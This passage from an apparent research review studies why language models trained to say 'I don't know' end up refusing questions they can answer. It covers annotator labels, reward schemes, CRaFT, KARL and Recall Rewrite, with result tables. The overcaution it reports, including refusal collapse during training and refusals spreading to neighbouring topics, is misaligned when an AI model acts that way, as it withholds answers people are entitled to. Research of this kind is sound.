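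Later proposals make the threshold adjustable. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gives 1 point for a correct answer and suggests a penalty of 1 for errors in homework help and 100 for errors in medical diagnosis. With the higher penalty, the model should answer only if its confidence is at least 99 percent. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) recommends stating the required confidence in the prompt, so that the same model can answer more or less readily as instructed. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that the reward in a similar rule provides an incentive but does not ensure that a model can estimate its own chance of being right.

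Rewards can also cause over-refusal when annotators are not involved. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B, a small open model, refused about 3 percent of a set of mathematics problems before training and about 99 percent after training with either of two standard scoring rules for confidence. Three variants of the rules kept refusals below 1 percent.

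*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyzes such collapses and connects them to vanishing gradients, the loss of the training signal. Many current methods sample several answers to a question and learn from the differences between their scores. If every answer is a refusal, all the scores are equal and the model has nothing to learn from. A model that has imitated too many refusals might therefore be hard to correct even with well-designed rewards.

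### When the scorer learns from someone else

Checking every fact in long answers during training is slow and expensive, so developers train a reward model to estimate the score. Kang and colleagues found that reward models are also less reliable when their training examples come from someone with different knowledge. In a small test, they trained reward models to judge whether answers were correct. Models that saw only correct answers to unfamiliar questions during training generally judged answers to such questions to be correct, while those that saw only wrong ones generally judged them to be wrong.

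They then built two reward models from Llama 2 7B to score short biographies and plot summaries. One was trained on 10,000 answers by GPT-3.5 and the other on 10,000 answers by Llama 2 7B itself, with the claims in both sets labeled by an automatic fact checker. GPT-3.5 could state true facts that Llama lacked, so the first reward model was trained to give high scores to claims it couldn't check, and it then overrated claims about unfamiliar subjects. Llama's answers about such subjects were mostly wrong, so the second reward model learned to give low scores to claims about them.

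The share of true facts in the final models' writing reflected this difference.

| Training | Biographies | Plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 47% | 45% |
| Plus rewards learned from GPT-3.5's answers | 53% | 54% |
| Plus rewards learned from Llama's answers | 64% | 80% |

When asked about the obscure puppet show *Sam and Friends*, the model trained only with supervised fine-tuning described a small yellow dog that lived with a boy named Jimmy. The model trained with the more cautious rewards described a series of short films featuring puppets, which is vaguer but much closer to the truth.

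GPT-3.5's answers probably differed from Llama's in style as well as knowledge, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of knowledge. But accurate labels alone did not prevent the problem. If people write a reward model's training answers, correct claims that are unfamiliar to the model could train it to score other unfamiliar claims too highly.

### Refusals taught to newer models

Unlearning experiments are another stand-in, because they train a model to refuse questions it can answer. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) describes a method that makes a model answer "No idea" to questions about selected facts. To see whether the refusals spread, the researchers asked 400 questions about neighboring topics, each in ten wordings. The model refused or produced broken refusal text in 4.2 percent of its 4,000 replies. The rate was 0.5 percent for questions about space missions and 9.0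 percent for questions close to the Cod Wars, a series of fishing disputes between Britain and Iceland.

The refusals spread modestly, which shows that training a model to refuse questions about facts it knows need not make it refuse every neighboring question. However, the training also included the 400 neighboring questions to preserve the model's answers to them. Demonstrations by an annotator who knows nothing about a subject would lack that protection, since someone who has never heard of statins will probably refuse the questions about beta blockers too.

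In *What the Abstention Option Measures*, Rath (2026) found that refusals spread much more widely in a multiple-choice setting. Rath trained SmolLM2-1.7B, a small open assistant, on about 52,000 general instructions with refusals mixed in. The refusals came from social-bias test questions that gave no basis for choosing between two people. Declining was the right response for anyone, so these examples did not reflect a gap in someone's knowledge. Rath then gave the model school science questions with "Cannot be determined" as an extra option that was never correct.

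| Share of refusal examples in training | Chose "Cannot be determined" | Accuracy without that option |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no further training | 14% | 76% |
| General instructions only | 3% | 76% |
| 1% | 63% | 77% |
| 2% | 85% | 68% |
| 5% | 85% | 76% |
| 7% | 95% | 75% |

The model retained most of its science knowledge, since its accuracy without the extra option barely changed in three of the four cases, but it had learned to choose that option when it was offered. When Rath put the refusals in several formats instead of one, the habit did not spread to other tests. People who ask an assistant about statins also don't usually attach a list of options, so the result is more useful as a warning about how little it can take to teach a refusal habit than as an estimate of what written "I don't know" answers would do.

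Learned refusals may also generalize more easily to some questions than to others. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) distinguishes hallucinations that draw on real associations with the subject from those that do not. After training on 1,000 refusals and 1,000 ordinary answers, a Llama model refused 82 percent of new questions that led to hallucinations without such associations, but no more than about a third of those that led to hallucinations based on them. The researchers attribute this difference to the model's internal activations, which are similar for hallucinations without real associations and varied for the others.

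A similar difficulty may arise when an annotator refuses questions that only the model can answer. Inside the model, these questions should look like any others it can answer, so they share no sign of ignorance that it could learn to associate with refusing. It might instead memorize the refusals individually, refuse more often in general, or learn to refuse based on something else the questions have in common, such as their subject.

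### Where human ignorance falls

None of these stand-ins is ignorant of the same things a person is. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (Sugiura, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) compared people and models on 3,968 questions from a Japanese quiz app. Players answered 41.6 percent correctly on average, while GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered 95.0 percent correctly.

Suppose people with the players' knowledge wrote demonstrations for a model that knows as much as GPT-4o, and refused every question they would have got wrong. They would refuse 58.4 percent of the questions. The model fails on only 5.0 percent, so even if all its failures were among the refusals, at least 53.4 percent of the demonstrations would be refusals of questions it can answer. A model that imitated them perfectly would refuse at least 56 percent of the questions it knows.

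This overstates the gap for ordinary annotation. The players could buzz in before they had seen the whole question, and GPT-4o scored only 44.2 percent when it saw the first quarter of each question. Nobody knows how skilled the players were, and annotators who can search would refuse far less often. But models clearly have more general knowledge than annotators, and newer models have probably widened the gap.

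People and GPT-4o also struggle with different kinds of question. GPT-4o answered 96.6 percent of questions correctly when the answer had its own Wikipedia article and 87.3 percent when it had no entry at all. People answered 41.9 and 40.5 percent correctly, so Wikipedia coverage made almost no difference for them. Some questions were easier for people. Two-thirds of players could name the portable camping light whose name comes from the ancient Greek word for a torch, but GPT-4o often answered "torch" instead of "lantern".

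*When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) found another difference between people and models, using French trivia questions graded from beginner to expert. On the topics that were hardest for models, they stayed close to chance at every level, while the accuracy of five French speakers declined gradually as the questions became harder. With so few people, the exact figures mean little, but the pattern is plausible. A person usually learns the basics of a subject before the details, whereas a model may lack even the basics if its training text seldom covered it.

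Annotators would then tend to refuse expert questions, including many in subjects that the model's training data covers thoroughly, and to answer easy questions, including some in subjects the data barely covers. A model could learn to refuse expert questions from their subject and difficulty alone, without relying on whether it can answer them. It might refuse detailed pharmacology questions while confidently answering questions about village footbridges, and its overall refusal rate could still look reasonable.

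Annotators' refusals follow the gaps in their own knowledge, a pattern that random placement cannot produce and another model's labels are unlikely to match. To test whether this pattern affects what a model learns, researchers could record which questions annotators refuse and train one model on those refusals. They would train a second model on the same number of refusals, shuffled among questions of similar difficulty on the same subject. If both models over-refuse equally on the same subjects, they have learned which subjects the annotators are weak in, and it mattered little which particular questions each annotator couldn't answer.

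## Over-refusal when the labels come from the model itself

A developer can keep annotators' ignorance out of refusal training by testing the model first and writing "I don't know" only for the questions it gets wrong. These labels are a control, because any over-refusal that remains must have another cause. Cheng and colleagues' baseline suggests that a lot remains. After training on its own labels, Llama refused about 43 percent of the questions it could answer.

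*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method. The model answers each training question once, and the question counts as certain if the answer matches the reference answer and uncertain if it doesn't. The main version keeps the correct answer in both groups and adds "I am sure" or "I am unsure", so the model is still trained to give correct answers to questions it got wrong. A variant replaces the answers to uncertain questions with an expression of uncertainty, and later researchers who use the name R-Tuning mostly mean this variant.

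One answer per question is a crude test. Zhang, Diao and colleagues mainly reported accuracy on the questions the model chose to answer, and how well its confidence ranked its answers. A model that refused nearly everything could still have high accuracy on the rest, so these results reveal little about over-refusal.

### Static and dynamic conflict

*Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) proposes two causes of over-refusal, both in the labels.

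Static conflict means that similar questions carry opposite labels. On MMLU, the multiple-choice test, they kept the answer if the model gave the correct letter a probability of at least 0.5 and replaced it with "I don't know" otherwise. A question at 0.52 and a near-twin at 0.48 therefore get opposite targets, and what the model learns from the refusal can spill over to the question it should answer. To measure the problem, they compared the model's internal vectors for the questions, r, and computed

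conflict rate = share of refusal examples i for which maxⱼ cos(rᵢ, rⱼ) > 0.97

where j runs over the answered examples. They found many such pairs in several combinations of model and dataset. Their derivation blames sudden jumps in the function that turns scores into probabilities, but that function is smooth. A cut-off is enough to separate two neighbors.

Dynamic conflict occurs when the model comes to know an answer during training but the label is still "I don't know". To detect it, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on questions it already answered well, a step they call rehearsal training, and tested it again. Of the 5,175 MMLU questions that initially scored below 0.5, 69 percent improved. On TriviaQA, only about 12 percent did after rehearsal on 1,000 questions. These figures count any improvement, even from 0.10 to 0.12, so they overstate how many labels became wrong.

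Human annotators can produce both static and dynamic conflict. Suppose that, nine times out of ten, a model can correctly name the enzymes blocked by aspirin and statins. One annotator knows that aspirin blocks cyclooxygenase and writes that. Another has never heard of HMG-CoA reductase and answers the statin question with "I don't know". This is static conflict, because the targets are opposite even though the questions are alike and the model can usually answer both. A third annotator refuses to date the Aldersby footbridge, which is appropriate at first because the model can't date it either. But a fourth has written a short history of the village that gives the date as 1911. Once the model has memorized that history, the refusal is outdated, which is dynamic conflict.

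With model-specific labels, static conflict arises mostly near the cut-off. Annotators can create it over facts the model knows perfectly well.

### The remedy and its results

The remedy, called CRaFT, selects training examples in five steps.

1. Test the model on every question and record how often it is right and how certain it is. On MMLU, certainty depends on how concentrated the probabilities of the four letters are. On TriviaQA, it is the average similarity of ten sampled answers.
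2. Fine-tune a copy on about 1,000 questions that the model already answers well, then test the copy on every question.
3. Keep the answer where the original model was right at least half the time. Below that, consider a refusal only if the copy did worse than the original, and discard the questions on which it improved.
4. From the remaining questions, keep the answers the model was most certain of and the refusals it was least certain of.
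5. Fine-tune the original model on this selection.

Step 3 deals with dynamic conflict, and step 4 deals with static conflict by leaving a gap between the two groups. Zhu and colleagues compared CRaFT with plain refusal training, which uses correctness alone. They did not publish an over-refusal rate, but their totals set limits on it. If a model was right on 66.8 percent of questions before training, and afterwards is right on 43.5 percent and wrong on 10.9 percent, the questions it used to get right and now refuses must make up at least 12.4 percent of all questions. The total number of refusals gives an upper limit. The table applies these limits to Llama 3 8B.

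| Test and training | Right | Wrong | Refused | Share of known questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, none | 66.8% | 33.1% | about 0% | |
| MMLU, plain refusal training | 63.9% | 21.6% | 14.5% | 0–22% |
| MMLU, CRaFT | 53.3% | 9.6% | 37.1% | 6–56% |
| TriviaQA, none | 66.8% | 33.2% | 0% | |
| TriviaQA, plain refusal training | 45.4% | 13.2% | 41.4% | 12–62% |
| TriviaQA, CRaFT | 43.5% | 10.9% | 45.6% | 19–68% |

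CRaFT gave fewer right answers than plain refusal training on both tests, and so did the older Llama 2 7B. It is hard to call this a cure for over-refusal. Zhu and colleagues count it as an improvement because wrong answers fell by more. Their score works out as

score = right − wrong × (right before training / wrong before training)

so for Llama 3 each wrong answer cancels about two right ones. Going from plain training to CRaFT on MMLU costs 10.6 points of right answers and removes 12.0 points of wrong ones. That is a good trade if an error does at least 0.88 times as much harm as a right answer does good, and a bad one otherwise. CRaFT makes a more cautious model whose answers are more reliable, which is worth having, but the known questions it refuses may well have increased.

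### Losses that have little to do with the labels

Some correct answers would have been lost whatever the labels were. Zhu and colleagues tested the trained models with a prompt that told them to say "I don't know" when they didn't know. That instruction alone cut the untrained Llama 3's correct answers on TriviaQA from 66.8 to 53.9 percent. Fine-tuning on ordinary answers, with no refusals, cut them to 55.0 percent. Plain refusal training cut them to 45.4 percent, but this further drop is less than half of the total.

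The result also depends on which weights are trained. *GRAIT* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same group, repeated the TriviaQA comparison with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. After plain refusal training with LoRA, Llama 3 answered 56.6 percent of the questions correctly and refused only about 15 percent, but it answered 28.3 percent incorrectly.

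Both groups of experiments also used four refusals for every answer, although Llama 3 fell below the cut-off on only 37 percent of the MMLU training questions. After step 3, CRaFT had about 1,600 refusal candidates left on MMLU, too few for 4,000 refusals in a set of 5,000, so its actual mix there is unclear. In *Purging the Gray Zone*, An, Lou and colleagues (2026) varied the mix in sets of 20,000 examples. As the share of answered questions in the set rose, the model gave more right answers and more wrong ones, so the choice of mix partly determines the over-refusal rate.

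Safety training can add to the problem. When Son and colleagues taught models safety refusals first and knowledge refusals second, factual accuracy fell substantially, while the reverse order largely preserved it.

### Why refusals spill over

The *GRAIT* follow-up also offers a reason to expect some over-refusal however carefully a developer sets the labels. It estimates how much one training example affects another question by

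influence = learning rate × (gradient of the training example · gradient of the other question)

The gradient is the direction of movement in the weights that changes the loss fastest. If two gradients point the same way, a step that makes one refusal more likely makes the other more likely too. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues calculated each refusal example's average influence toward refusing unknown questions and toward refusing known ones, and found a correlation of 0.886 between the two. The examples that best teach a model to refuse unknown questions therefore mostly push it to refuse known ones as well.

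They gave more weight to examples with a large difference between the two effects, and concluded that over-refusal "can only be alleviated". The results also depended heavily on which questions were answered in the training data. With only the best-known answers in training, Llama 3 got 50.4 percent of MMLU questions right and 6.9 percent wrong. With randomly chosen known answers, it got 61.4 percent right and 20.5 percent wrong. If the training data answers only questions that are easy for the model, the model probably learns to answer only easy questions.

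### Errors that look like knowledge

Refusal training depends on some internal difference between what the model knows and what it gets wrong. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* shows that this difference is slight for some errors. The researchers put 12,293 questions from Wikidata to Llama 3 8B and sorted its wrong answers by how much they depended on the subject, which they measured by blocking the model's attention to the subject's name and checking how far its predictions shifted. If the shift was larger than the average for correct answers, they classed the error as tied to the subject. Saying that Barack Obama was born in Chicago is tied to the subject, because the model has a real association between him and the city, while saying that the obscure Brenda Johnston was born in Portland is not.

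They then did two separate training runs, each with refusals for one kind of error, and tested the resulting models on 200 questions of each type.

| Refusals in training | Refused: errors not tied to the subject | Refused: errors tied to the subject | Refused: questions answered correctly before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors not tied to the subject | 82% | 28% | 29.5% |
| Errors tied to the subject | 23.5% | 33% | not given |

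In the first run, the model refused 28 percent of the subject-tied errors and 29.5 percent of the questions it used to get right, so it could not tell the two groups apart. It seems to have learned to refuse when it recalls little about a subject, which is only loosely related to being wrong. The researchers set their dividing line at the average for correct answers, so many correct answers must fall on the weak side of it, and those may be the ones the model began to refuse.

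Cleaner labels would not help much here, since the labels were already right for every training question. CRaFT doesn't address the problem either, because subject-tied errors tend to be confident and step 4 keeps the refusals on which the model is least certain. These errors made up 14 percent of Llama's answers about the subjects with the most Wikipedia views, compared with 1 percent for the least viewed, so ordinary users would encounter them fairly often.

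### Questions near the boundary

The *Gray Zone* study examines how much harm doubtful labels do. It uses a probe trained to predict from the model's activations whether the model will answer correctly. The probe draws a dividing plane through the space of activations, and a question's distance from the plane indicates how clear the case is. For the 10% of questions nearest the plane, the probe scored below 0.6 at separating right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance.

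They then trained Qwen3-8B on different quarters of the TriviaQA data. Their reliability score, which runs from 0 to 100, combines how well a model answers known questions with how well it refuses unknown ones. The score was 73.2 after training on the quarter nearest the boundary, 74.6 on the middle quarter and 77.6 on the farthest. R-Tuning without any filter scored 75.0. So doubtful labels near the boundary do harm, but removing them gained only 2.6 points, and An and colleagues say over-refusal remains an open problem.

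Their test with reading passages is more worrying because refusals spread to questions that hardly depend on the model's memory. Before refusal training, a model given a passage that contained the answer got 71.2 percent of questions right. After training with one version of the filter, it got 51.5 percent right and 9.2 percent wrong. It refused the remaining 39 percent or so, including at least 15 percent of the questions it used to answer correctly.

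### Scores for abstaining

Reinforcement learning can avoid out-of-date labels because it scores the model's current answers at every step. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. By the earlier formula, this makes answering worthwhile when the chance of being right is above 50 percent. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B, without access to search, on a set of factual questions called CRAG.

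| Training | Right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% |
| Reference answers only | 28.9% | 71.1% | 0% |
| R-Tuning | 25.8% | 39.5% | 34.7% |
| The model's own reasoning, with refusals | 40.4% | 48.1% | 11.5% |
| Three-way score | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% |

For R-Tuning, Wei and colleagues replaced an answer with a refusal only if the model had failed all 256 attempts at the question, so very few of the refusals can have been for questions it could answer. Its share of right answers still fell by 14.3 points. Training on reference answers alone lowered that share by 11.2 points, which again suggests that the fine-tuning caused more of the loss than the refusals did. The fourth model learned from its own written reasoning, which ended in "I don't know" for questions it never got right. Its share of right answers did not fall, but it hardly learned to refuse.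 The three-way score cut wrong answers by 28 points and right answers by 1.4 points.

The same scoring did worse when Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried it in *KARL*. Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 23.0 to 11.9 percent, and it refused 83 percent of questions. They trace the problem to early training, when many batches of sampled replies contain only errors and refusals. In those batches, a refusal always scores above average, so the model refuses more and has fewer chances to discover answers it could have given. In one setting, it soon refused every question and stopped learning.

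In their alternative, a refusal earns 1 point if none of the sampled replies is right and loses 1 point if any of them is. For half the questions in the first stage of training, they reward only right answers, which keeps the model trying to answer. When they did this for all the questions in that stage, the model stopped refusing altogether and never started again, as one would expect from Goldberg's argument.

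They trained Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions and also tested it on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The last column uses the same kind of limit as before.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Refused | Share of known questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 18.0% | 0.3% | |
| R-Tuning | 10.3% | 1.9% | 87.8% | at least 85% |
| Three-way score | 71.9% | 10.0% | 18.1% | at most 22% |
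| KARL | 80.0% | 10.9% | 9.1% | at most 11% |

The R-Tuning result is extreme, and it seems to come from the difference between the training data and the test. Zhu and colleagues gave the slightly older Llama 3 plain refusal training on MMLU, which is multiple choice like ARC-Challenge. The model then answered 79.4 percent of ARC-Challenge questions correctly and refused about 4 percent. Much the same labeling rule can therefore cause almost no over-refusal or almost total over-refusal on the same test, depending on what the model saw in training.

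The size of the reward matters as much as its form. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, gave a small model b points for "I don't know" and r points for a right answer to a grade-school mathematics problem. At first, about 70 percent of the model's answers were right, so answering earned more points on average only if b was below 0.7r. They define collapse as answering at most 20 percent of problems, and no run with b below 0.7r ended in collapse. When b was high enough, runs did collapse, even though the model could solve most of the problems it declined.

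### What remains for the knowledge gap to explain

In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, Llama's over-refusal rate with its own labels was about 70 percent of the rate with Mistral's labels and just over half of the rate with Baichuan's. This suggests that most of the over-refusal that might be blamed on a mismatch between another model's labels and Llama's knowledge would have occurred anyway, and part of the rest came from the larger number of refusals. Becker and colleagues similarly found, in a different setting, that one way of rewriting human answers to fit the model increased unnecessary refusals.

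But there is no fixed amount of over-refusal to subtract. With model-specific labels, the share of known questions refused ranged from about 5 percent at most to at least 85 percent, depending on the prompt, the mix of examples, the kind of fine-tuning and the test. If a model trained on annotators' refusals over-refuses, that is very little evidence about annotators until researchers repeat the training with the same number of refusals, assigned to questions by testing the model.

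A model's own labels are wrong mainly on facts it half knows, where losing an answer does the least harm. They cannot reproduce what happens when an annotator who has never heard of HMG-CoA reductase refuses a question the model may get right every time. Dropping doubtful questions near the boundary of the model's knowledge would leave that refusal in the training set, and no experiment has yet measured how far such refusals spread when people write them.

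## Measurements on answers that people wrote

Several researchers have studied the opposite gap, in which human answers contain information a model lacks. The most detailed study is by Becker and colleagues, who took 3,468 English opening prompts from OpenAssistant conversations, along with the answers volunteers had written. They tested which claims in those answers Qwen3-4B, a small base model, could recall. They then removed the claims it could not recall and compared training on the original and edited answers.

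### One answer, claim by claim

One prompt asked what dark matter is, and the volunteer described it as a hypothetical form of matter that does not interact with the electromagnetic field and makes up about 85 percent of the matter in the known universe. Becker and colleagues' method, Recall Rewrite, processes answers like this in five steps.

1. A second language model, GPT-5 mini, splits the answer into claims. It sets aside those that need no stored knowledge, such as opinions, and these always stay in the answer.
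2. For each remaining claim, GPT-5 mini writes five questions that ask for the fact without giving it away.
3. The base model answers each question twice, which gives ten answers per claim.
4. GPT-5 mini judges whether each answer states the claim, contradicts it or does neither. The claim counts as known if at least two questions drew an answer that states it and at most two drew an answer that contradicts it. The shorthand for this rule is 2/1/2/1, because one such answer is enough to count a question on either side.
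5. GPT-5 mini edits the unknown claims out and leaves the rest as it was. If too little remains to answer the prompt, a fixed refusal replaces the whole answer.

Seven claims behind the dark matter answer passed easily. The 85 percent figure failed because all ten answers gave 27 percent, which is dark matter's share of the universe's total mass and energy. So the edited answer ends after mentioning the electromagnetic field. The deleted figure was correct, but the rule tests only whether the model can recall a claim.

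Short answers can be lost entirely. Another volunteer correctly identified a lyric as being from "Dear Prudence" by the Beatles, but all ten of the base model's answers were U2's "Beautiful Day", so the demonstration became a refusal.

### How much of the answers the model knew

The volunteers' answers contained 39,853 claims that depended on stored knowledge. Qwen3-4B could recall 79.4 percent of them, and a second base model, OLMo 3 7B, could recall 80.7 percent. Qwen3-4B could recall every such claim in only 1,134 answers, so about two-thirds of the demonstrations trained it to state at least one thing it could not recall.

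The 79.4 percent figure depends on the rule for counting a claim as known. Becker and colleagues also tried a stricter rule, which required three questions where both answers stated the claim, and the known share fell to 53.6 percent. When they ignored contradictions, the share rose to 84.7 percent.

Some of the "unknown" labels are also mistakes. One volunteer wrote that Warsaw became the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth in 1596. Nine of the model's ten answers gave that year, but three named the wrong city, so the claim was labeled unknown. A nearly identical claim in the volunteer's answer was not. About 5 percent of the removed claims had at least six model answers supporting them, and 19 percent had none contradicting them.

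A model may also know a fact but fail to produce it when asked directly. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that leading models had stored nearly all the facts tested but could not directly recall 26 to 34 percent of them. When the models reasoned first, this fell to 11 or 12 percent. The dark matter figure may be an example. One of Qwen3-4B's answers added that ordinary matter accounts for about 5 percent of the universe. Dark matter's share of all matter is then 27 / (27 + 5), or 84 percent, so the model could have come close to the volunteer's number by working it out.

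### Ordinary fine-tuning compared with Recall Rewrite

Becker and colleagues then tested the two trained models on 1,000 requests. Of these, 500 came from WildHalu, which asks for a paragraph about a real entity such as a product, place or piece of software. About half of these entities have no Wikipedia page. The other 500 requests asked for biographies of people with Wikipedia pages. Language models split each response into claims and checked them against Google results or Wikipedia.

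| | Original answers | Recall Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| WildHalu: refusals out of 500 | 2 | 55 |
| WildHalu: supported claims | 8,059 | 6,157 |
| WildHalu: share of claims supported | 76.6% | 84.2% |
| WildHalu: same share where both models answered | 79% | 84% |
| Biographies: refusals out of 500 | 4 | 252 |
| Biographies: supported claims | 5,061 | 2,561 |
| Biographies: share of claims supported | 36.0% | 56.2% |
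| Biographies: same share where both models answered | 49% | 56% |

The standard score for such tests, FActScore, makes the improvement look much larger. It averages the share of supported claims over all requests, and this version counts a refusal as fully supported, so a model that refused every request would score 100. On biographies the score rose from 34.1 to 76.4, but the 252 refusals contributed 50.4 of the 76.4 points. The biographies the model wrote averaged only about 52 percent.

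The plain share of supported claims is a better measure, but it can still mislead, because a model that refuses hard requests is scored only on the easier ones. The rows for requests that both models answered remove this effect. On biographies, the gain shrinks from 20 points to about 8, so most of it came from which people the model chose to write about. On WildHalu, the gain shrinks from 8 points to about 5.

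Choosing well which subjects to refuse is still useful. For the people whom only the Recall Rewrite model refused to describe, about 22 percent of the claims made by the model trained on the original answers were true, against 49 percent for the people both models described. One of the people only the Recall Rewrite model refused to describe was Maja Jager, a Danish archer, whom the other model described as a Swedish singer. The Recall Rewrite model's refusals on WildHalu were less accurate. Eight of the 55 were about subjects that the other model had described mostly correctly. One was Lovenox, a drug for blood clots, and all 21 of the other model's claims about it were true.

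Whether Recall Rewrite is worthwhile depends on the requests. On biographies, it removed roughly 7,000 false claims and lost 2,500 true ones. On WildHalu, it removed about 1,300 false claims and lost 1,900 true ones, which is worthwhile only if a false claim does considerably more harm than a true one does good.

### Changing only the share of known claims

The edited training set differed from the original both in its unknown claims and in containing 302 refusals. To isolate the effect of the claims, Becker and colleagues built three training sets with the same prompts, each with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. They dropped claims at random until known ones made up 100, 50 or 0 percent of the remaining knowledge-dependent claims.

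| Known claims in training | WildHalu: refusals | WildHalu: share supported | Biographies: refusals | Biographies: share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97 | 84.7% | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 45 | 78.7% | 13 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 22 | 79.0% | 4 | 39.1% |

Unknown claims clearly did harm, but the last two rows barely differ. Gekhman and colleagues had found a roughly linear effect with short answers, which these results don't show. The model trained only on unknown claims made fewer claims, including fewer true ones, than the 50 percent model, but was about as accurate. Its training answers were shorter, at 12.6 claims on average against 13.8, which may have hidden some of the harm. The main omission is that no training set had between 50 and 100 percent unknown claims, the range where the volunteers' real answers lie.

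The refusals are more revealing than the accuracy. All three models trained on 302 refusals, yet one refused to write 214 biographies and another refused only 4. A model whose other training answers contained only things it knew also refused to write about unfamiliar people, while a model whose answers included things it did not know mostly wrote about such people anyway. The guessing account predicts this difference. The interference that Kaplan and colleagues describe could explain lost facts, but it does not obviously explain why a model would stop refusing.

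The number of refusals in the training set also matters. When Becker and colleagues kept the 2/1/2/1 rule but cut the training refusals from 302 to 100, the model refused 66 biographies instead of 252, and the supported share fell from 56.2 to 43.9 percent. With four other versions of the rule, also with 100 training refusals, the model refused between 34 and 65 biographies, and the number did not clearly follow the strictness of the rule. Differences of that size may be due to chance. The drop from 214 to 13 is too large to dismiss as chance, though it comes from one base model and one dataset.

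### Other ways to fit answers to the model

Becker and colleagues compared Recall Rewrite with three alternatives, all applied to the same OpenAssistant prompts.

FLAME keeps the human answer when a prompt needs no factual knowledge. For other prompts, the base model is given similar prompts with their human answers, and the answer it generates becomes the demonstration. Evidence Rewrite also starts from the base model's answer, has the model expand it, and keeps only the claims that Wikipedia supports. UNIT-cut starts from the human answer and deletes the claims to which the base model assigns the lowest probability in context.

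| Method | Starting text | WildHalu: supported claims | WildHalu: share | Biographies: supported claims | Biographies: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | Human | 8,059 | 76.6% | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| FLAME | Model, for factual prompts | 7,882 | 73.0% | 5,066 | 34.0% |
| Evidence Rewrite | Model, for factual prompts | 7,842 | 80.1% | 3,663 | 42.3% |
| UNIT-cut | Human | 8,111 | 81.2% | 5,043 | 45.1% |
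| Recall Rewrite | Human | 6,157 | 84.2% | 2,561 | 56.2% |

UNIT-cut looks better here than its second place suggests. The model trained on its answers made about as many true claims as the model trained on the original answers, but roughly 600 fewer false claims on WildHalu and 2,900 fewer on biographies. It also hardly ever refused. When Recall Rewrite's training data had only 100 refusals, its share of supported claims on biographies was slightly below UNIT-cut's, so Recall Rewrite's lead on biographies seems to depend on the refusals that GPT-5 mini wrote.

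Training on answers the model wrote itself did not help on its own. FLAME assumes that a model writing from memory stays within what it knows, but a base model also invents things, and FLAME uses those inventions as training targets. It also discards any fact in the human answer that the model knew but did not mention. The Evidence Rewrite results support the first explanation, since checking the model's answers raised the supported share by 7 to 8 points over FLAME.

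### FLAME's original result

*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned Llama-2 70B on 3,200 human answers from OpenAssistant. It fine-tuned a second copy on the same data, but replaced the human answers with the model's own for the 1,013 prompts that called for facts. Both models then wrote biographies of 183 people.

| Llama-2 70B | Share of facts correct | Correct facts per biography | Wrong facts per biography |
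|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, shown five sample biographies | 53.1% | 15.3 | 13.5 |
| Trained on human answers | 44.7% | 21.1 | 26.8 |
| Trained with FLAME | 49.5% | 19.9 | 19.5 |

Training on human answers made the model write more, and most of the additional facts were wrong. FLAME removed over a quarter of the errors, but also about one correct fact per biography. For two other sets of factual prompts, results rose from 38.6 to 41.4 percent on one and barely changed on the other.

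Model size may explain why the two studies disagree. A model with 70 billion weights probably writes more accurate training answers than one with 4 billion. In a pilot by Lin and colleagues, training Llama-2 7B on its own biographies slightly lowered its accuracy, from the base model's 39.1 percent to 37.9 percent. Nobody has tested FLAME across a range of model sizes, and the two studies also used different model families and training settings.

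The pilot also closely approximated an annotator who can search. The same 7B model wrote a second set of biographies using Wikipedia passages, and 55.4 percent of the facts in them were correct. Lin and colleagues then trained the model on those biographies without showing it the passages. It scored 35.7 percent, about two points below the version trained on biographies written without passages. The gap is small, but a difference between human and machine style cannot explain it because the same model wrote both sets.

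Preference training made the drop in accuracy much larger. When Lin and colleagues trained the model to prefer the biographies written with Wikipedia over its unaided ones, accuracy fell to 23.5 percent and the number of wrong facts per biography rose from 23.7 to 34.9. When they used only the model's unaided biographies, ranked by accuracy, the trained model's accuracy reached 41.6 percent. An annotator who ranks a well-researched answer above the model's own attempt could therefore reduce accuracy more than one who only writes such an answer.

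### Other human-written datasets

In *Navigating the Helpfulness-Truthfulness Trade-Off with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* (2025), which introduced UNIT-cut, Wu, Ni and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on LFRQA, a set of long human-written answers full of details that a writer would normally have to look up. As they raised the portion of LFRQA used in training from 10 to 100 percent, the share of the model's claims that were true fell from 56.5 to 50.2 percent on biographies and from 82.2 to 73.8 percent on WildHalu.

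When Wu and colleagues removed the quarter of claims that the model was least certain of, more data made the model more truthful, which suggests that more training alone did not cause that decline. A short training run did not prevent the decline, which appeared after only three passes through the data.

Removing claims lowered the resulting models' helpfulness, as rated by GPT-4o, which was instructed to ignore whether the answers were true. Adding LIMA, a small set of carefully chosen demonstrations, had the opposite effect, making models more helpful but less truthful. One LIMA answer, for example, cites a 2009 paper on how glial cells migrate in the brain, which Wu and colleagues think is probably too obscure for the model to have learned.

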